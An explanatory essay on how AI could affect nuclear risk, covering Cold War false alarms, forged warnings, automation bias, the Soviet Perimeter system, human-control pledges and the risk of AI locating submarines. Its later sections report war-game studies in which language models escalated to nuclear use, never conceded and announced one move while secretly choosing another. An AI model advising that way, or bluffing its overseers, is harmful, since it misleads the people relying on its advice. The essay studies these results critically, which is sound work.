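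Experts also disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater deny that the country came close to nuclear war in 1980, because people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a serious crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. The officers did well, but they also had clues that the alarms were false. The 1980 numbers were nonsense, and the attack reported in 1983 was implausibly small. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, people were sceptical from the beginning because tensions were low. Someone skilled at forging an attack warning would try to remove all of these clues.

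### What an AI would have made of the data

Lin argues that an AI used to combine all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so recognising the error takes someone who can look outside the data.

Forden's account of the same morning suggests a limit to this argument. The officers checked the raw satellite data and the radar stations, which the simulation had not touched, so they did not need evidence from beyond the sensors. An AI connected to those raw feeds could have made the same comparison, probably faster, but an AI that received only the merged picture could not have. Which data the AI receives may therefore matter as much as how capable it is. Lin's argument is strongest when a forger can corrupt every feed. Human officers would struggle with that too,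 but they could still ask why anyone would attack that day.

An AI would probably have rejected the random numbers in the 1980 false alarm. The 1983 alarm is a harder case, because a system trained on earlier satellite images might never have seen that alignment of sun and clouds.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could make warnings more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Other software could look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. This second use seems especially promising because technical faults have caused several of the known false alarms.

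Agahi's main reservation is that recognising a launch is easier than recognising an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a large rocket off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its path looked to the crews like that of an American submarine missile sent to blind their radars. A better missile detector would not have shown them what the rocket was for. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that satellite data reassured him, because Russia could still watch the American missile fields around the clock.

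### Why fewer false alarms may not be enough

If real attacks are very rare, most alarms will be false even when the warning system is excellent. The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose that a serious false alarm happens once a decade, or 0.1 times a year on average. The chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, and the system detects 99% of real attacks. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

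(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Now suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, reducing them to one per century. The 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.01, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 9%, a large improvement. Ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

A forger can undo most of this improvement. Say there is a 5% chance each year that someone gets a convincing fake attack into the system. False alarms from all causes then total 0.06 a year, and the chance that an alarm is real falls below 2%. Software that filters out false alarms from clouds and broken chips may not help, because the forger would design the fake to get past it. Officers might still trust the alarm because the system had hardly ever been wrong before.

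The forger can also choose when to fake an attack. Suppose a severe crisis raises the yearly chance of a real attack to 5%. Without forgery, an alarm would then be real about 33% of the time with the old system and about 83% of the time with the improved one. Officers would have good statistical reasons to believe the improved system just when a forger would most want them to. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, because each one could lead to a terrible mistake, but leaders should not treat having fewer of them as a reason to spend less time checking.

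### Where forged data would do most harm

Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* treats a country's nuclear forces as a network. Sensors, command posts and weapons are the nodes, and communication links are the pathways between them. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can cripple it. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them is harder to break. The effect of a cyberattack also depends on how entangled the nuclear network is with conventional forces. Schneider combines the two features in a table:

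| | A few large nodes, limited pathways | Many small nodes, multiple pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a country depends on a few separate hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what hitting them would achieve and may be tempted to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, hitting one in a conventional war could make the other side fear for its nuclear weapons. With many small shared nodes, a single attack does less damage, but the system is so complicated that its users may not foresee the effects. These are hypotheses from network theory, and the table ranks the dangers but does not estimate their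 probabilities.

Modern American warning networks have features of both columns. They have so many sensors that faking the readings of one would achieve little, because software can compare them with the others and discard the error. But all the readings go to a few large processing centres. An attacker could try to shut one down, for example by cutting its electricity, but backups would probably limit the effect. Schneider worries more about someone inserting or changing data there. The operators may not understand the algorithms that process the data, so even a small manipulation could make them distrust everything on their screens. Schneider concludes that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous kind and among the most likely, especially if a country's forces are already on high alert.

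Losing trust in the data is a different problem from believing a fake attack. Operators who distrust their data might ignore a real warning as well as a false one. Their leaders might also conclude that an enemy is blinding them before a strike.

Research on ordinary cyber operations is more reassuring. Schneider summarises war games, survey experiments, statistical studies of many cyber incidents and research on hacking during conventional wars. All of them suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and can sometimes calm them. Researchers' proposed explanations are that the physical damage is usually small and short-lived, that the attacks are poorly suited to coercion, and that people react to them less emotionally than to more open uses of force. Schneider also reports that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, particularly when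 cyber weaknesses might be the cause.

These findings apply only partly to forged warnings. A government that discovers a hack can respond to it as a hack, but a president who believes a forged warning thinks missiles are coming. The caution about false alarms is more relevant, and it suggests that officers would benefit from training that includes some forged warnings. Too much of this training could also be harmful, because a country whose officers doubt every warning may lose confidence that it can respond to a real one.

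### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, and that AI output often sounds confident when it is wrong.

Psychologists have observed this bias in experiments. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to point them out, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The volunteers without an aid did better on the monitoring task.

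More recent work suggests that people's experience with AI affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to be slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this holds for soldiers and politicians, a short introduction to AI could make them worse at judging its advice.

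Neither experiment put trained officers in front of a nuclear warning. In the real cases between 1979 and 1983, officers rightly doubted their computers. But Petrov's satellites were new, and American officers dealt with false indications all the time. An AI that had been right for twenty years would give its operators much less practice at doubting it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where participants worried that people who depend on automation may lose the skills they need when it fails. Some participants also thought that AI could correct for human biases by presenting evidence in a more balanced way.

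Agahi gives an example from conventional war. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster than before. Agahi concludes that people must verify the intelligence behind an AI's assessment before they act on it. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would have little time to do so.

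### Forged messages that reached leaders

A forger can also bypass the warning system and deceive leaders directly. During the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fabricated news story about an Israeli threat to destroy his country with nuclear weapons by writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false.

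Neither of these forgeries needed AI, but AI makes such deceptions easier to produce and more convincing. In 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers. Schneider also raises a hypothetical case in which an attacker inserts deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings or images) into military communication links.

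None of these cases led to the use of force. A phone call is much weaker evidence of an attack than a warning system showing incoming missiles, and a president can check it against sensors and the advice of senior commanders. Forged calls or videos may be most dangerous when they come before a false warning, because leaders who already expect an attack would find the warning easier to believe.

### Reviews, second sources and more time

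In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for new fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These regular, independent reviews aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. AI may make both assumptions wrong. Williams also worries that AI could speed up events so much that people cannot keep up without it.

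A good review might have prevented the 1980 alarms. Reviewers could have seen that NORAD should not send test messages in the format of an attack report, even without predicting which chip would fail. But reviews will not find every problem. GAO wrote in 1981 that radars could misread objects again because no system can cover all exceptions, and four years later it found that false events had continued despite the repairs. Reviews would also be largely secret, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a government had acted on the results.

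A second source of evidence helped stop both American alarms, and both superpowers added further checks afterwards. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that could watch the missile fields from another angle. An equivalent check on AI would let officers see some of the raw data separately from the AI's merged picture. A second AI would help less if it were trained on the same examples or used the same feeds.

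Countries could also share warning data, as the Clinton administration planned to do with Russia through a joint centre. But Forden argues that Russia would never trust the United States to warn it of an American attack.

More time to decide would help with any kind of false warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop discussed using AI to gain that time, but they also pointed out other ways to gain it. The workshop's report recommends comparing AI with simpler technology and with changes in doctrine and organisation before adopting it.

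Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today, proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This second proposal would do more to protect against false warnings, especially if new weapons shorten the warning time. A leader who waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating cannot start a war because of a faulty chip or a forged radar track. But the country would have to absorb a real attack before responding, which is easier to accept for a country with submarines at sea than for one that could lose its whole arsenal.

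## Would a state let a machine decide, and what would it do?

A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could launch on warning, at the risk of acting on a false alarm. It could also arrange to retaliate even if its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose during the Cold War, and Russia inherited it. No other known system has come closer to delegating the decision to launch.

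### How Perimeter worked

The system was Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

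Perimeter therefore automated the judgment that the leaders could no longer give orders and the transfer of their authority. The official in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch, although he would probably have known little more than what the sensors had detected.

Perimeter also had to detect an explosion before it acted. Sunlight on high clouds, which fooled a Soviet satellite in 1983, could not have triggered its seismic and radiation sensors. A leader who trusted Perimeter also had less reason to fire at the first warning, because he could expect retaliation even if he waited and died. This may have made a mistaken launch less likely. The danger came from rarer combinations of events, such as a nuclear accident while communications with Moscow were down for another reason.

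A second Soviet program shows that a machine can do harm even if it cannot launch weapons. VRYAN was a computer model that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selected data that mostly confirmed their belief in American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

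### The proposal for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They worried that a first strike with hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles or nuclear-armed underwater drones might destroy the command network before the president could order retaliation, and that an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike. Schwartz and Horowitz quote their conclusion that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

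The proposal addresses a real weakness, because American submarines would probably survive a first strike but their crews would still need an order. The difficulty is deciding when the machine should act. If it waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, both the machine and its links to the submarines would have to survive them. Links that sturdy could instead carry an order from whoever was next in line for the presidency. If the machine acted before the explosions, it would have to rely on warning data, and every kind of false alarm from the Cold War could start a war because no officer would be there to doubt it.

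Few specialists support letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, still want a human to make every decision about targeting and use. Schwartz and Horowitz also oppose automation, and they argue that the surest way to reduce the temptation to automate is to have forces that can survive a first strike.

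### Why leaders might refuse

P. W. Singer, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on AI and nuclear war, goes further and argues, mainly on political grounds, that no government is likely to hand over the decision, now or later. He says leaders trust their own judgment too much to give a machine the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice when they disagree with it. He finds the idea of an elected leader deferring to an AI absurd even for a Supreme Court nomination. He adds that a democratic leader who proposed automating nuclear launch would face a public outcry, and that a dictator would be even less willing to give the power away.

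Singer also thinks armed forces have little need for AI in this decision. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, using AI to track targets that moved or hid. But nuclear targets are usually large, and planners choose most of them in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study covered only requests the military chose to publish, so it is useful evidence about the military's general priorities but weak evidence about launch authority.

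A state would also face technical obstacles. An enemy would try to manipulate the data going into the machine, and developers have found it very hard to make AI systems resist this kind of attack. Training data would be even scarcer than for early warning, because there is none from past nuclear wars.

The political argument is convincing for leaders who expect to be alive when the decision comes, but less so for a system like Perimeter, which took no power from Soviet leaders while they could still use it. A leader could guard his authority jealously and still want retaliation after his death. The technical obstacles might not stop him either, if he thought the alternative to an unreliable machine was no retaliation.

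### Why an automatic threat might be useful

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have a similar effect, because the computer would not take into account that a launch would be ruinous for its own side unless it was programmed to.

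Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not explicitly threaten a nuclear attack. Participants then read a second version, in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. Some participants read that Putin kept control of the launch. Others read that an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was running.

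In the first experiment, in September 2023, about half of the 800 members of the public read about an automatic nuclear threat and the rest about an ordinary one. Those who read about the automatic system rated Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. In this group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat.

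Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. This time they left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. People still found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both nuclear threats in random order. On average, they put the probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 38.5% under the ordinary threat and 39.1% under the automatic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. On the full seven-point scale, their support fell by only 0.18 points.

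Automation therefore made the threat more credible to the public, but among politicians it only made the threat somewhat more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have answered this way because they were less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or because they thought an unprecedented machine would make it easier to justify backing down.

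The experiments also left out what may be the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine exists and is on. Participants learned this from their own side's intelligence agencies. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a real government would struggle to prove it. The government would not want to share the system's code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Others would also suspect a bluff, since bluffing could bring the same advantage without the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest", and they expect most leaders not to automate nuclear use.

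Schwartz and Horowitz disagree with Singer mainly about the exceptions. They can imagine a government taking the risk if it feared a strike on its leaders, or if it was losing a conventional war and wanted to force the other side to stop. This seems plausible, because a leader who expects to lose power or be killed may accept dangers he would otherwise reject. The machine in their scenario would also be much more dangerous than Perimeter. It would launch in response to a sensor reading, without waiting for a nuclear explosion, in the middle of a conventional war when the sky could be full of real missiles and aircraft.

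### What governments have promised

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in varying terms, that people will keep control over any nuclear use. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known of these statements in Lima in November 2024. As War on the Rocks reported, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not a treaty. In the United States, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Singer cites both as obstacles to delegation, but accepts that governments can change or ignore laws.

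The promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States used similar language in a joint paper that year. The Lima statement mentions only the decision. Only a promise that covers informing the president would seem to apply to an AI that assessed early-warning data. Lin finds it unclear whether governments mean "the loop" to include warning assessments and targeting recommendations.

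According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the nuclear-armed states share a "broad but loose consensus" but have no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI. "Human in the loop" has a more precise meaning for weapons in general. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. Even this definition would allow a lot of automation in nuclear command. Perimeter would arguably have met it, because an official in the bunker still had to order the launch.

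Lin describes a more modern way to keep such a promise without achieving much. Suppose AI handles everything from collecting satellite and radar data to making a high-confidence recommendation, and the national leader only has to approve it. A human is in the loop, but all of the leader's information comes from the machine. Automation bias would make a refusal even less likely. Lin therefore prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which also lack firm definitions but at least make governments think about what the person is supposed to do.

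Daryl Kimball raises a similar concern in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He fears that faster AI-supported operations could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He quotes the current head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military AI, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI than uses such as intelligence analysis and conventional planning. Both accounts can be true, because a command can rely on AI to process data without giving it a role in launch decisions. But the promises cover data processing less clearly than other uses.

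Even a precise promise would be hard to check. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to watch the other build submarines and missile silos and test its missiles, but satellites cannot show what software a command centre runs. Lin argues that inspectors would not help much either, because they would need to see the running code, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

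Schwartz and Horowitz agree that checking compliance might be impossible, but they still favour a legally binding ban on automated launch, which countries would also write into their own laws. A government that broke a formal public commitment would face worse consequences if others found out. The ban would probably work best against automation used as a threat, because a government cannot frighten anyone with a machine it keeps secret. It would do less to prevent a secret system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, because that system would work whether or not the enemy knew about it.

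### What language models did in a simulated crisis

No public evidence shows how a military AI would advise a government in a real nuclear crisis, but researchers have tested commercial language models in simulated ones. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models play invented countries in war games. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

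The King's College London study behind the "bloodthirsty" headline was a much more elaborate test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

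On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its next action and separately chose the one it would actually take, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each option but not the number Payne used to rank it.

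The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels of the ladder. Each column except the last also counts games in which the model went above that level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

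These percentages come from small samples. Payne counts 14 appearances for each model, including both sides of the game it played against itself, so Gemini's 7% is one case and GPT-5.2's 14% is two.

GPT-5.2's two cases of all-out war both resulted from an accident rule, which Payne had included to imitate misunderstandings and technical failures. When a model chose a nuclear option, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other, and the rule turned both choices into all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy first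 strike.

### What the 95% measures

In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's study, or 95%, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond on at least one turn. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. News coverage emphasised the 95% figure. Singer's article says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which makes it sound like a share of decisions rather than games.

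The share of individual decisions was much lower. Payne counts 28 actions at or above the tactical level after which the game continued. Even if both sides had also ended every game at that level, the total would be 70 of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%. Some of those choices were not nuclear attacks, because two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities or launch a strategic strike. Payne also reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games, which makes the figure even easier to misread.

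Still, the models used nuclear weapons in most games, and it would be extraordinary for a real government to use them even once in a crisis. The models also never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when they were losing. The most conciliatory choice any of them made was to return to the positions they had held before the crisis.

The rules and scenarios gave them reasons to behave this way, and a player who took both literally would have found restraint irrational. The side that chose the higher rung usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The scoring reduced each side's military forces after nuclear combat but did not count civilian deaths. Several scenarios included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect or encourage other challengers. In the first-strike scenario, according to the instructions, failing to attack first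 meant "certain destruction".

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of a more desperate story. The result is still a good reason not to judge a model's caution from calm scenarios alone.

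### A larger test with a different result

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a test of eight models from American and Chinese developers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text added that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. This produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

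For each escalation scenario, the model recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of responses that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

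A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but the models' preference for particular positions was too small to explain much of the inconsistency. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

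The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the added sentences about danger did. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. The added sentences raised a model's rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries could be sensible, since nuclear doctrines differ and a few countries threaten early use. The test cannot show whether a model understands those doctrines or is repeating stereotypes from its training data.

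### Why the results differ

The two studies used some different model versions, but both included GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical level in 64% of its games in Payne's simulation but recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time in the benchmark. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests.

Part of it is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 choices. Suppose that each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in a game would be:

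1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or about 47%.

This is only an illustration, because choices in a crisis are not independent. It shows that a model could recommend nuclear use very rarely and still use nuclear weapons in a large share of long games.

The rest probably comes from the differences between playing a leader and giving advice. Payne's models faced an opponent that might escalate on any turn, and they could win by escalating further. In the benchmark, a model answered one question, got no response and had nothing to win. Payne also gave the fictional leaders personalities. One was cunning, dramatic and very tolerant of risk, which may have led the model playing him to take chances.

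The benchmark's format may also have distorted its results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of the escalation prompts and let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 responses, mostly proposing combinations such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list may therefore make models look more decisive than they would if they could answer freely.

### How far the simulations apply to real decisions

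Neither study compared the models with people who faced the same questions. This matters because human players also use nuclear weapons in games. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Players in a game, human or machine, do not face the consequences, so a high rate of nuclear use there is poor evidence of what the same players would do with real weapons.

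The simulations also cannot show how likely a government is to follow a model's advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose it. A military would probably give any model custom instructions, documents and tools, which could change the model's behaviour in either direction. Developers have released newer models since both studies.

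The results are more relevant to staff officers who might use a model to draft options for a commander. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might recommend something else if asked again. A model that readily suggested nuclear threats could also lead the officer to include them among the options more often. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system a military plans to use, with repeated runs and different countries in the leading role. Payne's results suggest adding long crises and deadlines to those tests, because GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it was about to lose.

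## Nuclear danger from AI that never touches launch systems

A government could keep people in charge of every nuclear decision and still end up in a nuclear war that AI helped to cause. Singer doubts that leaders will ever delegate a launch and thinks this is the real danger. He argues in AI Frontiers that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war because it drives an arms race, encourages miscalculation and enables weapons that leave leaders less time to think. Many nuclear specialists also worry that AI could find an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons, a risk Singer hardly mentions.

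In 2017 the research organisation RAND held three workshops on these questions with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that participants generally agreed AI could seriously weaken nuclear deterrence by 2040 but disagreed about how. Those Geist and Lohn call Complacents thought that tasks such as telling a missile launcher from a decoy would be too hard for even advanced AI. Alarmists replied that AI only had to look effective to frighten a rival. Subversionists expected countries to trick each other's AI, with mixed results. A country that can fool an enemy's tracking system may feel safer, but one that thinks it can fool an enemy's warning system may be tempted to attack.

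### Finding submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI could locate all of a country's submarines and mobile missiles, a rival might be tempted to destroy them first. The country that owned them might then launch early for fear of losing them.

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines make very little of it. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan for such a network, with five layers from the seabed to space. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles claim that one AI system could cut an enemy submarine's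 chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, responded that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the target's signature.

Two recent studies are much more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that of the technologies in this debate, only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that new sensors will help the hiding side more than the searching side, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. The range at which passive sonar can detect a submarine seems to be shrinking as submarines get quieter,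 despite better signal processing.

Stefanick's reassurance is strongest for the United States, whose submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in waters near home that aircraft, ships and mines can defend.

A partial improvement in detection would not be enough for a disarming strike. As an illustration, suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and its rival has a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all eight is:

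0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

That leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. In practice, the submarines' chances of survival would not be independent, because a breakthrough might reveal all eight together and a successful decoy might hide several.

The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. It did not attack. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so this history is weak evidence of what a country would do if it could find all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once.

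The sceptics' forecasts could fail if AI greatly speeds up military research and manufacturing. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, letting the leading country deploy large systems before its rivals could respond. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that nuclear forces change slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Generous, Cook and Pruet knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority, but warned that a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

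AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to trust predictions about the 2040s less than predictions about the next few years. Still, even with better software, searching an entire ocean would take a huge number of physical sensors, some of them in waters where the other side could find and sabotage them.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. The trucks are probably easier to find than submarines, but one that has been found can still drive away before a weapon arrives.

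In a RAND model described by Geist and Lohn, an attacker firing from a submarine ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover all the places one mobile launcher could have reached. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. The attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to the launchers, which the other side would probably notice and find extremely alarming.

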